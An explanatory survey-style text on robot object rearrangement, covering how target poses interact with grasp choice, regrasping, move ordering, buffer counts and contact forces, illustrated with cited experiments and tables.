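A plain can looks the same to the user at every heading, but different headings may require very different arm movements. Suppose the robot grips the can from the side nearest its base, with its wrist 12 cm from the can's axis, and the can's target is 60 cm in front of the base. If the can keeps its heading, the wrist ends up 48 cm from the base. If the target pose includes a half turn, the wrist has to end up 72 cm from the base, and the arm has to reach around to the far side of the can.

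A robot that treats the can's heading as part of the goal may therefore needlessly reject an easy placement. Letting the robot choose among 12 headings, as Liu, Patamia and colleagues did, avoids this but makes a good option harder to find. In two of the three can cases where the robot found no usable option, the later search found feasible ones ranked about 18th and 85th out of 384.

### Choosing the grasp and the placement together

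If the user will accept more than one placement, the robot can choose the placement and the grasp at the same time. Shanthi and Hermans (2024), in *Pick and Place Planning is Better than Pick Planning then Place Planning*, look for the pair that minimises

−ln F(grasp) − ln G(placement)

where F is the estimated probability that the grasp will succeed and G scores how well the placement suits the task. This is the same as maximising F × G. Suppose a firm grasp has an F of 0.95 but leaves only a poor placement with a G of 0.3, while a slightly weaker grasp has an F of 0.85 and allows a placement with a G of 0.8. A robot that picks the best grasp first takes the firm one and ends up with a product of 0.29. Choosing jointly gives 0.68.

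The arm must also be able to reach both poses without anything colliding. To check for collisions at the target, the program adds the shape of the hand and wrist to the object's point cloud, then tests whether the combined shape fits. If the hand held the book by its far edge, the combined shape would stick through the back of the shelf.

Shanthi and Hermans tested this on a real arm with a multi-fingered hand and ten objects. They set a target the arm couldn't reach, on a table with four to seven other objects, and had the robot place the object as close to it as possible. Joint planning succeeded in 80% of 30 trials. When the robot planned the grasp first, it lifted the object about as often but placed it successfully less often, mainly because the chosen grasp left no feasible placement. When the robot also had to pick the object out of clutter and pack it next to others, joint planning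 succeeded in 69% of 16 trials. Grasp-first planning did nearly as well with light clutter but failed with denser clutter.

Success in the first test meant that the object was on the table and everything was still upright, so the 80% doesn't measure how often the object reached a given target pose. The method also assumes that the object doesn't move in the hand, but such movement was the most common cause of failure.

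A grasp can also work at the start and end of a movement but fail in between. *B4P* (Leebron, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stick that has to pass through a narrow gap on its way to a shelf. The robot can pick it up in several places, but only a grasp near the middle gets it through. The paper's planner searches outwards from many possible grasps and placements at once until two searches meet. If those searches assumed different grasps, the planner applies the first grasp to the whole path and repairs any collisions.

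In one simulated maze, only one of 21 grasps could get the object to its target region. The planner ran 30 searches in parallel and solved all ten trials in an average of 5.4 seconds. A simpler method, which picked a random grasp for each search, solved four within two minutes. Both methods had a perfect description of the scene, which a robot with a camera wouldn't have.

Some new planners still choose the grasp first. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026) ranks grasps by how accurately the arm can reach them and how far it has to move, then plans the transfer to the target separately. It reports that the reach check was sufficient for choosing a grasp in the task tested. That may be true when the target has plenty of room around it, but the bookshelf case shows how choosing the grasp first can fail.

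### Putting the object down and trying again

Sometimes no single grasp works for both the starting pose and the target pose. Suppose the book starts in a box with its spine against the side, so the robot can hold only the opposite edge. It can still shelve the book by standing it on the table, letting go and picking it up again by the spine.

In *Differentiable Object Pose Connectivity Metrics for Regrasp Sequence Optimization*, Qin, Wan and Harada (2026) call a grasp that works at two poses a shared grasp. If the start and the target have none, the robot needs an intermediate pose that shares one grasp with the start and another with the target. Their program uses a neural network to estimate which grasps work at each pose, then shifts and turns the intermediate pose to increase the number of shared grasps. If one intermediate pose isn't enough, the program tries two, and so on up to five.

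They tested the program on 50 pairs of start and target poses per object, all of which needed at least one stop. With its stricter setting, it found a valid sequence for 94% of the pairs with a bunny figurine, 48% with a bottle and 10% with a mug. The researchers suggest that this may reflect how many ways each object can rest on a table, which they put at seven for the bunny, five for the bottle and two for the mug. Another test supports this explanation by showing that the program could find good stops for a mug when they existed. On mug problems known to be solvable with one stop, between 71% and 84% of the stops it proposed were valid.

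A robot can create more resting poses by using other objects as supports. In *Learning to Regrasp by Learning to Place* (Cheng, Mo and Shao, 2021), a robot holding a spoon the wrong way puts it down, moves a mug into position, rests the spoon on the mug and then picks it up with the grasp it needs. To find such sequences, the system builds a graph in which each node is a stable arrangement of all the objects and each link is one pick and place.

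The system reached the desired grasp in 83.3% of 30 simulated scenes, while a version that guessed resting poses at random never did. Most failures came from resting poses that turned out to be unstable. A spoon might also slide to the bottom of a bowl, where the gripper couldn't grasp it. Planning is also slow, since building the graph alone takes roughly 35 to 40 seconds for two or three objects.

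Costanzo, Stelter and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulation Planning and Control for Shelf Replenishment*, avoid the stop by changing the grasp in mid-air. Their robot loosens its grip just enough for the object to hang from the fingers like a pendulum, and the hand turns while the object stays upright. This lets the robot pick a product up from above and slide it onto a shelf from the front. In simulated tests with four shelf heights, the planner found a solution for only two of the shelves with a fixed grasp, but for all four with pivoting. The method suits groceries that have to stand upright, but not a book that has to be turned on its side.

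### Holding an object so that someone can use it

A grasp can get an object to its target and still be wrong for what comes next. Suppose a robot has to hand someone a knife, and the target pose has the handle pointing towards the person. The robot can meet this target while gripping the handle, which leaves only the blade for the person to take. The goal must therefore also require the grasp to leave the handle free. *Object Handovers* (2020), a review, cites evidence that people finish their next task sooner when the robot's grasp takes that task into account, because they don't have to adjust the object after receiving it.

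A robot that will use the tool itself needs to hold it by the handle. *GOTT* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a power drill in 20 scenes. The robot had to pick up the drill by the handle, not the chuck (the part that grips the drill bit), and rotate it by 45 degrees.

| How the robot chose the grasp | Held the drill | Completed the rotation | Suitable grasp | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
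| At random | 100% | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| Arm can follow the whole movement | 95% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Same, with the part to hold chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 70% | 85% | 65% |

Checking the whole movement in advance made the rotation more reliable but didn't make the grasp more suitable. In the last row, a vision-language model looked at pictures of the drill from four sides and marked the part to hold. Restricting the robot to the handle left it fewer grasps to choose from, so it completed the rotation less often, but more than twice as many trials ended with a usable drill. Three other models achieved between 50% and 60% on all three conditions.

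The right part to hold depends on the task as well as the object. In tests from *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026), a robot had to hold a stick by one end to push a cube with the other, and a cup by its handle to pour from it. A robot may also need one grasp to carry a tool and another to use it. *DexGO* (2026) therefore gives a robot hand goals that combine moving an object with changing the grasp, such as switching from wrapping the hand around a tool to carry it to pinching the tool to drive a screw.

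## Does the target determine the path and the order of moves?

A robot can hold a book correctly and still hit the shelf while putting it in. Suppose the slot faces the robot, and the book starts 40 cm in front of the shelf and 50 cm to the left of the slot. If the hand carries the book in a straight line to the target, the book approaches the slot diagonally and hits the books next to it. The hand has to bring the book to a point in front of the slot first, then slide it in.

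The target pose doesn't include this intermediate position, the approach pose. For RPDiff's simulated bookshelf and cabinet, Simeonov and colleagues found it by shifting the target pose towards the opening, using the opening's direction from the simulator. For the mug, they shifted it along the axis through the handle. They had to choose the correct direction along that axis, because the opposite one would have brought the mug in from the wrong side of the rack. On the real arm, they used rules of thumb for each task. They say a better system would predict poses along the way, or even the whole path.

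On an open table, one general rule can replace this knowledge of each task. In their system for placing a single box, Liu and colleagues put every waypoint at a fixed offset from the grasp pose or the release pose. The gripper approaches in the direction it points, lifts the box by a set height, crosses to a point the same height above the target and comes down. This can fail on a shelf. If the set height is 10 cm and there is only 5 cm between the top of a book and the board above it, the planned path goes through the board.

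A program can often use the target and the shapes around it to find a way in. The system described in *IM-ENGINE* (2026), which generates robot training data, starts with the object at its target, such as a plate in a rack, and works backwards. It tries many short sequences of small shifts and turns, discards those that cause a collision, and makes the first move of the best remaining sequence. It repeats this until the plate is in the open, then reverses the escape path to get an insertion path. The system uses this path as the starting point for a search in a physics simulator. Without it, the search rarely finds the way in. Escaping is probably easier than inserting because most moves that avoid a collision lead outwards, whereas from a distance the slot is a small opening in a large space.

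The goal usually doesn't need to include the approach pose, as long as the shapes involved are known. In RPDiff's real-robot experiments, the full shapes of the carried objects were unknown, which is one reason the team added waypoints by hand.

### When the path itself matters

Avoiding collisions isn't always enough. If a robot has to carry a full kettle to a cup, a planner that checks only for collisions may tip the kettle on the way because that movement is easier for the arm.

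One remedy is to make the goal a sequence of poses. *Object-Centric Dexterous Manipulation from Human Motion Data* (2024) writes it as

G = (g₁, g₂, …, g_T)

where each g contains a rotation and a shift, plus a joint angle if the object has a moving part such as a lid. A single target pose is the special case T = 1.

*SPOT* (Hsu, Wen et al., 2024) taught a robot such sequences from videos of people. A program tracks the kettle and the cup in each video and records the kettle's poses relative to the cup, so that demonstrations from different tables can be combined. A diffusion model learns to predict the next poses from the current one. The robot carries out the first few, then looks and predicts again, which lets it respond if the kettle slips. Another network determines when the task is finished and the gripper should open, which a target pose doesn't specify either. With eight demonstrations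 filmed on an iPhone, the real robot completed all the tasks and obeyed constraints that nobody had written down as rules, such as keeping a container upright.

However, a demonstrated sequence includes accidental details as well as necessary ones. If the person in the video swung the kettle around a fruit bowl, a robot that copies the sequence may make the same detour after the bowl is gone. A written limit, such as a tilt below 10 degrees until the spout is within 15 cm of the cup, would let the planner choose any path that respects it, but someone has to think of the limit first.

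### Which object has to move first?

When there are several objects, a target may be free of obstacles on the way but occupied by something else. Take three jars in a row on a table, with salt at 10 cm, pepper at 20 cm and sugar at 30 cm. Each has to move 10 cm to the right. The salt can't go to its target until the pepper has left, and the pepper can't go until the sugar has left. Planners record this in a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each object to any object that must move first:

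salt → pepper → sugar

No arrow leaves the sugar, so it can go straight to 40 cm. The pepper moves next, then the salt, so the three jars take three moves.

Now suppose that only the salt and the pepper have to move, and they have to swap places:

salt → pepper → salt

The arrows form a cycle, so neither jar can move straight to its target. The robot has to put the salt in a buffer, which is a temporary spot, move the pepper to its target, and then move the salt to its own. This takes three moves for two jars.

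A rearrangement problem is monotone if the robot can solve it by moving each object at most once, which is true of the chain but not of the swap.

The arrows depend on the starting arrangement as well as the targets. If the three jars in the chain had started at 50, 60 and 70 cm, the same targets would have been free from the start and any order would have worked. Gravity can also add arrows, because a saucer has to be placed before the cup that belongs on it. *Test-Time Spatial Reasoning for Robot Manipulation Using Generative Real-to-Sim* (2026) defines a solution as an ordered list of target poses and accounts for the fact that each object may settle into a slightly different pose after the robot lets go. In a row of dominoes, for example, one bad placement can knock over the others.

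Some cycles exist only because the goal assigns each object a specific place. If two identical cans have each other's positions as their targets, a robot that follows those assignments makes three moves and the table ends up looking the same. If the goal allows either can to go in either place, the robot doesn't need to move them.

### How many extra moves does a cycle cost?

In *Complexity Results and Fast Methods for Optimal Tabletop Rearrangement with Overhand Grasps*, Han, Stiffler and colleagues (2017) worked out the minimum number of moves under some simplifying assumptions. The robot grasps each object from above and lifts it clear of the others, so they never block its path. The objects stand on a flat surface and are not stacked, and there is always enough space off to the side to put objects down temporarily.

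Under these assumptions, the number of extra moves equals the size of the graph's minimum feedback vertex set, which is the smallest set of objects whose removal leaves no cycles. In a cycle, each object occupies another's target, so the robot has to move at least one of them to a buffer. Once the robot has broken every cycle, there is always a remaining object whose target is free. The robot moves these objects one at a time, then moves the objects in the buffers to their targets.

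The number of moves depends on which objects go to the buffers. Suppose a tray has to go where two jars are standing, and both jars have to go where the tray is. The graph has two cycles, and the tray is in both. The robot can finish in four moves if it sets the tray aside, but needs five if it sets the jars aside.

Finding the smallest set is easy with three objects but hard in general. Han and colleagues proved that finding the most efficient sequence of moves is NP-hard, even when no target overlaps a starting position, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Without overlaps, the robot needs no extra moves, but finding the order that minimises gripper travel is a version of the travelling salesman problem. The overlapping case is harder because fast methods can get as close as desired to the shortest route but have no such guarantee for the smallest set.

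These results describe the worst case. In tests where each object depended on two others on average, exact methods found the smallest set for more than 30 objects within a few seconds.

### How many free spots does the robot need?

A plan with many extra moves may need little free space. If three separate pairs of jars have to swap places, the robot makes three extra moves, but it can use the same buffer each time. In *Minimizing Running Buffers for Tabletop Object Rearrangement*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) call the buffers in use at any one moment running buffers, and look for the plan that needs the fewest at once. If a kitchen counter has room for only two extra objects, the robot can do the task only if that minimum is two or less.

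The table applies both measures to the examples so far and two others.

| Task | Objects | Fewest moves | Buffers in use at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three jars | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Swap of two jars | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Three jars that each take the next one's place, in a ring | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tray and two jars | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Three separate swaps | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Six long, thin boxes whose targets each cross all six starting positions | 6 | 11 | 5 |

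The last row, from Gao and colleagues, is the worst possible case because no box can go to its target until the other five have left.

It isn't always possible to minimise both the total number of trips to a buffer and the number of objects in buffers at a time. Gao and colleagues give an example with ten thin boxes in which the robot needs three trips, or four if it may have only two boxes in buffers at a time. They say such conflicts are rare.

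Finding the lowest number of running buffers is also NP-hard. For equal cylinders, a fair model of cans and jars, Gao and colleagues proved that some arrangements of n objects need at least on the order of √n buffers. If the cylinders are interchangeable, their method never needs more than about 109√n buffers, but this bound is mainly theoretical because it exceeds n until there are about 12,000 cylinders. More usefully, they found that random arrangements generally need few buffers, and their fastest exact method can handle over a hundred objects.

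All of these counts assume that the robot carries one object at a time. *Push-Placement* (2026) shortens the sequence by combining placing with pushing, so that a swap doesn't take three separate actions. *Virtues of Ordered Chaos* (2026) lets the robot topple a stack of blocks instead of taking it apart. With nine blocks and no spare stack locations, the planner found a solution at least 90% of the time, whereas without toppling it needed eight spare locations to do as well. Toppling is useful for wooden blocks but not for fragile objects such as crockery.

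### Planning when the robot reaches in from the front

The assumption that the robot can lift objects clear of one another fails inside a cupboard. A jar at the front blocks the arm from reaching the one behind it, even if their targets don't overlap. The buffers may also have to be inside the cupboard, where a badly chosen one can block the next move.

In *VARP*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a planner for this setting, using a simulated cupboard that is open only at the front and holds four to eight cylinders. A program draws two pictures for the planner, one of the cylinders' current positions and one of their target positions, with each cylinder in a different colour. A neural network marks which cylinder to pick up and then where to put it. It learned from about 100,000 solutions by a slower planner that uses tree search to explore possible sequences of moves.

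A geometric program then tests the network's most promising suggestions and discards any in which the arm would hit something. It also rejects moves that would put a cylinder back where it already is. Finally, the planner simulates the next three moves, and if the network keeps choosing the same cylinder, it has to pick another.

| Planner | Tasks solved | Planning time | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
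| VARP | 98.3% | 0.40 s | 13.6 |
| Tree search, which produced the training data | 89.5% | 8.67 s | 9.5 |
| PERTS, an earlier search method | 68.3% | 2.20 s | 40.3 |
| Transporter Network, an earlier learned method | 21.9% | 0.06 s | 7.3 |

VARP solved more tasks than the tree search planner it learned from, which had a limit of 60 seconds per task. It also made more moves, but the average move counts may exaggerate the difference. They seem to include only solved tasks, since the Transporter Network has the lowest average despite failing most of the time. VARP's average would then include difficult tasks that the planner didn't finish.

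Most of VARP's success came from the checks. Without them, the network solved 37% of the tasks overall and 8% of those with eight cylinders. VARP became less reliable with more objects than it had trained on, solving 91% of tasks with nine cylinders and 64% with ten. On a real arm, it solved all 11 tasks, which had three to six cylinders.

Ren and colleagues also moved two to five cylinders after the robot had made three moves. VARP still finished 97.5% of these tasks, compared with 91.0% for the tree search, which was allowed to replan once. When they moved two cylinders after every second robot move, VARP finished 94.5% and the tree search 62.5%. The right order of moves changed in these tests even though the targets stayed the same, which is a good reason to leave the order out of the goal if the user doesn't care about it.

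VARP still addresses a fairly easy version of the problem, because all the cylinders have the same shape, their orientation doesn't matter, and another system has to supply their positions.

### Searching for the arrangement and the order together

The planners above receive a target for every object. The system in *Planning from Point Clouds over Continuous Actions for Multi-object Rearrangement* receives only a function that tests whether a point cloud is an acceptable final arrangement, so it has to find both the target poses and the order of the moves. This system is also called SPOT, but it is not the SPOT that learned to carry a kettle.

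This SPOT plans by moving parts of a point cloud:

1. One network estimates which objects the robot could move now, and another (TAX-PoseD) suggests a few transforms for each object.
2. The program applies each transform to a copy of the point cloud, which produces a set of possible next scenes.
3. It gives each scene a score and continues from the one with the lowest score. If a sequence leads nowhere, it can go back to an earlier scene.
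4. It stops when it has found enough scenes that pass the goal test, or when it reaches a limit.

This is a standard algorithm called A*. The score is

f = g + h

where g is the cost of the moves so far and h is an estimate of how much is left to do. The cost rises with every move, and rises further if objects would overlap or if the move is unlike those in the demonstrations. A third network adds a penalty when it expects the real result to differ from the plan. Moving a plate with a cup on it is an example, because the plan moves only the plate's points, but the real cup would probably fall off.

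The estimate h is specific to the task. For a stack with red on top, green in the middle and blue at the bottom, h is the number of blocks that are out of place. It is 2 when all three blocks are on the table and 1 once the green block is on the blue one.

The developers tested SPOT on stacking three blocks in simulation and on clearing a real table, where the robot had to stack plates, bowls and cups on one plate. The results table shows how often each version found a plan and how often the robot completed the task.

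| Version | Blocks: plan found | Blocks: completed | Table: plan found | Table: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 88% | 63% | 100% | 86% |
| Without the network that chooses objects | 86% | 60% | 93% | 64% |
| Random sequences of suggested moves | 26% | 21% | 57% | 14% |

The table-clearing test had only 14 starting arrangements, so 86% and 64% are 12 and 9 successes. The network that chooses objects made little difference with blocks, and a difference of three successes in 14 is weak evidence that it helped with dishes. The comparison with random sequences is much clearer.

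Another test examined the search itself. In a version without it, the program always takes the suggested move with the best h and never goes back. The developers also tested 3D Diffusion Policy, which doesn't plan ahead and had trained on 23 demonstrations of the task. These are the rates at which the robot completed the stack:

| Moves needed | SPOT | Best next move only | 3D Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
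| 2 | 78% | 43% | 13% |
| 3 | 58% | 7% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Search matters most for long tasks, probably because the first moves often take a wrong stack apart without bringing any block closer to its final place. A program that considers one move at a time can't identify which of these moves will help later. But search is slow, taking an average of 49 seconds for a four-move task, and SPOT completed fewer than a third of those tasks.

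SPOT sometimes found a shorter sequence of moves than a person had used. In one demonstration, a person used an extra move to take a cup off a plate. SPOT first moved the cup beside the plate, which left room to stack the bowls directly.

### Efficient orders and required orders

Often the order affects only how long the job takes. The legged robot in *ALORE* (2026), which moves large objects, chooses the order and assigns objects to targets to finish as soon as possible. *Multi-Agent Monte Carlo Tree Search for Makespan-Efficient Object Rearrangement in Cluttered Spaces* (Ren, Kim and Tharmasanthiran, 2026) describes a similar method for several robots working at the same time. In Han and colleagues' simulations with interchangeable objects and no overlaps, a random order made the gripper's route about twice as long as necessary with ten objects and six times as long with 200. The robot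 can make this choice without the user's input, since a slow route still produces the right arrangement.

In other cases, the order of moves is part of the user's request. If a user asks a robot to wipe a shelf and put the jars back where they were, every jar's target pose is the same as its current pose, so the dependency graph has no arrows and the plan with the fewest moves is to do nothing. If the jars start on the table instead, the planner puts them on the dirty shelf and stops, because the final poses are the same whether or not the robot has wiped the shelf.

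A test of the final scene can't detect differences in the order of moves either. In a shelf-packing test, SPOT found a plan in all 500 runs and the robot completed 84% of them. The success measure for Points2Plans, an earlier planner for the same task, accounts for whether an object already on the shelf blocks the spot for the next one. SPOT's developers couldn't copy this measure exactly. Their version accepts an item placed behind another as long as the robot doesn't disturb the one in front. In the final point cloud, the item at the back looks the same whether it went in first or last. The system in *Test-Time Spatial Reasoning for Robot Manipulation Using Generative Real-to-Sim* outputs an ordered list, but its reward also depends only on the settled scene.

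Sometimes a more detailed description of the end state is enough to determine the order of moves. If the goal includes a clean shelf, and the planner's model includes the fact that a cloth can't reach under a jar, the planner can infer that the robot must wipe the shelf before placing the jar. This requires a state that records dirt as well as poses. But some requirements apply throughout the task. If a user wants the doorway kept clear while the robot moves boxes around a room, even the most detailed description of the final room can't show whether the doorway stayed clear.

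The user can specify a required order by giving the robot several goals in turn. For the shelf, these would be target poses for the jars on the table, then a sequence of poses that takes the cloth across the shelf, then target poses for the jars back on the shelf. A complete list may be stricter than necessary, since the user probably doesn't mind which jar goes back first. Adding the user's requirements to the dependency graph as extra arrows would be more flexible, because the planner could choose the rest of the order.

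These extra arrows can conflict with the geometric ones. In the chain of three jars, the sugar had to move first to make room for the pepper. If the user wants the sugar to reach its place last, the two requirements form a cycle. The sugar has to wait in a buffer while the pepper and the salt move, and the task takes four moves instead of three.

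## What does the target leave out about force, contact and damage?

Suppose a robot moves two eggs from a bowl to an egg box. It sets the first down gently but squeezes the second hard enough to crack the shell, though the egg holds together and ends up in its hollow. Both eggs are now in their target poses, and a depth camera would record the same point cloud for each, even though the second is cracked and a shop couldn't sell it.

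The formal definition of rearrangement describes a scene as a list of poses, without speeds, masses or friction. Batra and colleagues left these out deliberately. They use the state only to describe the start and the goal, and take no position on what happens in between. They exclude tasks that destroy objects on purpose, such as cutting and drilling. They do allow for accidents, such as a dropped plate that breaks, but a list of poses can't record a crack. Their "do no harm" test doesn't help here, because it covers the rest of the scene, not the object in the gripper.

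### How a position becomes a force

Many arm controllers behave like a spring stretched between the gripper's actual position and the position it is supposed to reach. If something blocks the gripper, it pushes with a force of

F = k × d

where d is the remaining distance and k is the controller's stiffness. Suppose the robot is putting down a mug, and the target is 5 mm inside the table because the camera misjudged the table's height. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the arm presses the mug down with 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 N, about the weight of a 1 kg bag of sugar. With 20,000 N/m, it presses with 100 N, the weight of ten bags. The table stops the mug at the same height in both cases, so the final pose hardly differs.

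A soft arm is safer here but has trouble when the task needs force. Suppose a plug needs a push of 30 N to slide into its socket, and the target is the plug's final pose. The arm's push weakens as the plug gets closer to the target. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the push falls to 30 N when the plug is still 15 mm short, and the plug stops there. The stiffer arm gets to within 1.5 mm. To push the plug all the way in with the soft arm, the programmer has to use the target position to command a force, by setting it at least 15 mm beyond the plug's intended final position.

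### Arms that give way

Robot engineers developed two standard answers in the 1980s. Impedance control lets the programmer choose how the arm gives way when it touches something. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, use a version that calculates the gripper's acceleration as

a = a* − k_p(x − x*) − k_v(v − v*)

where x and v are the gripper's position and velocity, the asterisks mark the planned values, and k_p and k_v set the stiffness and damping. The controller repeats this 1,000 times a second and converts the result into motor torques. The stiffness can differ by direction. For a peg that has to go into a hole, a programmer might make the arm stiff along the hole and soft sideways, so that the rim of the hole can nudge the peg into line.

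Hybrid force and position control instead sets a position target in some directions and a force target in others. To wipe a table, the robot follows a path across the surface while pressing down with a constant force, say 5 N. An impedance controller can also press with 5 N if its target position is slightly below the surface (2.5 mm at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, or 0.25 mm at 20,000 N/m), but the force will be wrong if the table is higher or lower than estimated.

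| Height of the tabletop | Impedance, 2,000 N/m | Impedance, 20,000 N/m | Force control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm lower than expected | no contact | no contact | 5 N |
| As expected | 5 N | 5 N | 5 N |
| 5 mm higher than expected | 15 N | 105 N | 5 N |

Force control requires a force reading and the direction the surface faces, but a moderately compliant controller is often enough for wiping. Parés-Morlans and colleagues had π0.5, the general-purpose control model, erase marks from a whiteboard without force sensing, and it succeeded in all 40 trials. They credit the compliant controller, which kept the eraser on the board by itself. In tests for *FAWAM* (2026), a force-aware control model, π0.5 erased a board in only nine of 20 trials. The robots and training data differed, so the controller may not fully explain the gap, but a gap this large is a reason to check how an arm handles contact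 before attributing failures to the model that directs it.

### How much does physics take care of?

Batra and colleagues' argument about the key, which fits into the lock only if it is turned the right way, also applies to some forces. A book's weight presses it onto the shelf, so nobody has to specify that force. For sturdy objects on ordinary shelves, a target pose and a fairly soft arm are probably all the robot needs.

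A target pose specifies where an object should be, but the object can be there under very different forces. A key that is fully in the lock has the same pose whether the robot pushes it with 5 N or 100 N, as long as nothing bends. A pose also doesn't show whether two surfaces are pressed together. A robot that glues a handle onto a mug may need to hold it there for a minute. If it lets go after a second, the handle stays in the same place but the joint is much weaker.

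A robot turning to a lock may also need to feel the contact that guides it. Parés-Morlans and colleagues used keys that looked identical but had different lengths, so a camera couldn't show when a key was fully in. The correct final position depended on the key. The robot had to detect it from the sudden resistance at the end, and kept pushing if it missed this.

The team improved π0.5 by first changing its training to give it more practice at small corrections, then adding readings from a force sensor in the wrist. Each figure in the table comes from 40 trials on a real arm.

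| Task | Original π0.5 | With new training | With new training and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key into lock | 15.0% | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| Pressing a button until it locks | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Power plug into socket | 30.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| USB plug into port | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Erasing a whiteboard | 100.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

Force readings helped most with the key and the button, where force is the main sign that the job is finished. They made no clear difference with the two plugs, where the main difficulty is sub-millimetre alignment. Replacing the force readings with random noise cut success with the key from 60% to 5%. That drop exaggerates the value of force sensing, because the model succeeded 37.5% of the time with no force input at all, so the noise itself must have done some harm.

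A different kind of sensor did help with USB plugs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TacGooseBumps*, covered the pressure sensor on a robot's finger with a film of small rubber domes. A sideways force tilts the domes and changes the pressure pattern beneath them, so the sensor can register forces along its surface as well as straight into it. The robot plugged in a USB connector in 12 of 20 trials using cameras alone, 15 with the bare pressure sensor and 19 with the domes. Robots that had the domes but received no pressure readings succeeded in only 11 to 13 trials, so a better grip doesn't explain the improvement.

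Force sensing also helps in tasks that need steady contact. FAWAM's four tasks were erasing a board, peeling a cucumber, pivoting a box and wiping a vase. Two models that used only cameras averaged 47.5% and 48.75%, while an earlier force-aware model averaged 63.75% and FAWAM's base model averaged 73.75%. Further training on corrections raised the base model's average to 85%.

However, a robot with a force sensor can complete more tasks and still be rougher with the parts. *FAVLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured success and peak force on a gear-assembly task. The camera-only model succeeded in 63.3% of trials, with an average peak force of 12.5 N. Training it to predict upcoming forces raised success to 70.0% and peak force to 13.6 N. TA-VLA, an earlier model that also receives force readings, had a peak force of 13.5 N. The full FAVLA system reached 90.0% success with a peak force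 of 7.6 N. It updates its movements more often when it predicts that contact will change, and gives the force readings more weight at those moments.

### Same placement, cracked egg

Like an arm, a gripper can turn a position into a force. If the robot commands its fingers to close completely around an egg, their target positions are inside the egg, so the fingers press on the shell.

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, estimated how often this would cause damage. They had existing control models pick up and place objects in two simulators that treat everything as unbreakable. After each run, a separate program used the recorded finger positions and directions to calculate how much force the object could withstand when gripped that way. The run counted as damaging if the recorded grip force exceeded that limit. The table gives the combined results of ten models in one of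 the simulators, with 120 attempts per object.

| Object | Task completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Walnut | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Strawberry | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Paper cup | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Boiled potato | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Egg | 45.0% | 0.8% |

The models completed the egg task 54 times and damaged the egg in 53 of them. A benchmark that checked only the final position would have counted all 54 as successes.

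The standard for "damaged" is strict. The typical limit for an egg was about 5 N per finger, the force at which a crack starts on the inside of the shell. In published compression tests, half-eggshells broke at about 35 to 50 N. Park and colleagues chose the lower limit because US grading rules downgrade an egg for even a hairline crack. For the most delicate objects, the typical damaging grip was two to six times the limit, or 10 to 30 N if that range holds for eggs, so many of the 53 eggs would probably have cracked without breaking open. A potato counts as damaged once 1% of its volume is permanently deformed, which someone eating it might not notice. The damage calculations still need checking against real robots, and they don't cover drops or knocks.

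One possible cause is that the models' commands to the gripper were mostly "fully open" or "fully closed", with little difference between an egg and a walnut. Such models often learn from demonstrations that record the gripper only as open or closed, so the data contain no example of a gentle grip.

Park and colleagues retrained one model on data in which the gripper closed by a suitable amount for each object. On the delicate objects, the share of attempts that succeeded without damage rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but overall success fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. Damage-free success rose from zero to 58.3% with potatoes but stayed at zero with eggs and paper cups. The descriptions in the retraining data did not distinguish paper cups from plastic ones.

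Even an ideal closing width for each type of object wouldn't be enough, because objects of the same type vary. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (Kang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cherry tomato that has softened for two days. It looks almost the same, but the fingers have to close further to hold it, while the force it needs changes much less. The team built a gripper for about $150 that can apply as little as 0.45 N, low enough for a potato chip, which needs between 0.9 and 1.8 N. The Franka Hand, a common research gripper, can't apply less than 30 N.

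Kang and colleagues compared two versions of their controller on six real tasks with foods, a milk bag and a dropper. The version that chose a force held the object without slipping or damage in 59.4% of trials, compared with 36.1% for the version that chose a finger width. In a further test on three of the tasks, removing the touch sensor reduced good grasps from 60.0% to 36.7%, and updating the force only five times a second reduced them to 26.7%. When the robot had to insert a rigid peg or block, their controller did about as well as a simpler one that also chose a force. Rigid objects can withstand a wide range of grips, so success depended mainly on accurate positioning.

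Raw eggs are still difficult for real robots. *MIM-VLA* (2026) describes a model that senses contact through the gripper's own motor. In its test, the robot had to pick up an object, hold it for ten seconds and release it intact. It succeeded in 50% of trials with breakable objects it had trained on, such as an Oreo, but in only 30% (six of 20) with a raw egg, which it hadn't trained on.

The goal can include force. *VisForce* (2026) gives the robot a desired grip force, but the robot also has to make good use of its force readings. With the desired force given in words, the robot completed 4, 1 and 1 of 20 trials per task on three multi-stage tasks when it received the measured force as numbers, and 13, 4 and 4 when it received the measured force in visual form.

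A robot can also damage an egg while putting it down. Li, Yang and colleagues had a robot place raw eggs in a cup that measured the load. Dropping an egg produced a short, sharp peak in the load, while a controlled placement produced a lower, longer peak. The robot put the eggs down more gently when its touch sensor had rubber domes, and some eggs from the trials without the domes had visible cracks. A success rate alone may not show this difference.

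### Weight that the camera can't see

A target pose also leaves out an object's mass, which affects how the object moves when pushed. Suppose a 300 g block has a 500 g weight hidden inside, 4 cm to the right of its middle. The combined centre of mass is then 2.5 cm to the right of the middle (500 ÷ 800 × 4). If the robot pushes at the middle, the block turns instead of sliding straight ahead. The target pose is the same as for a block without the weight, but reaching it takes different pushes.

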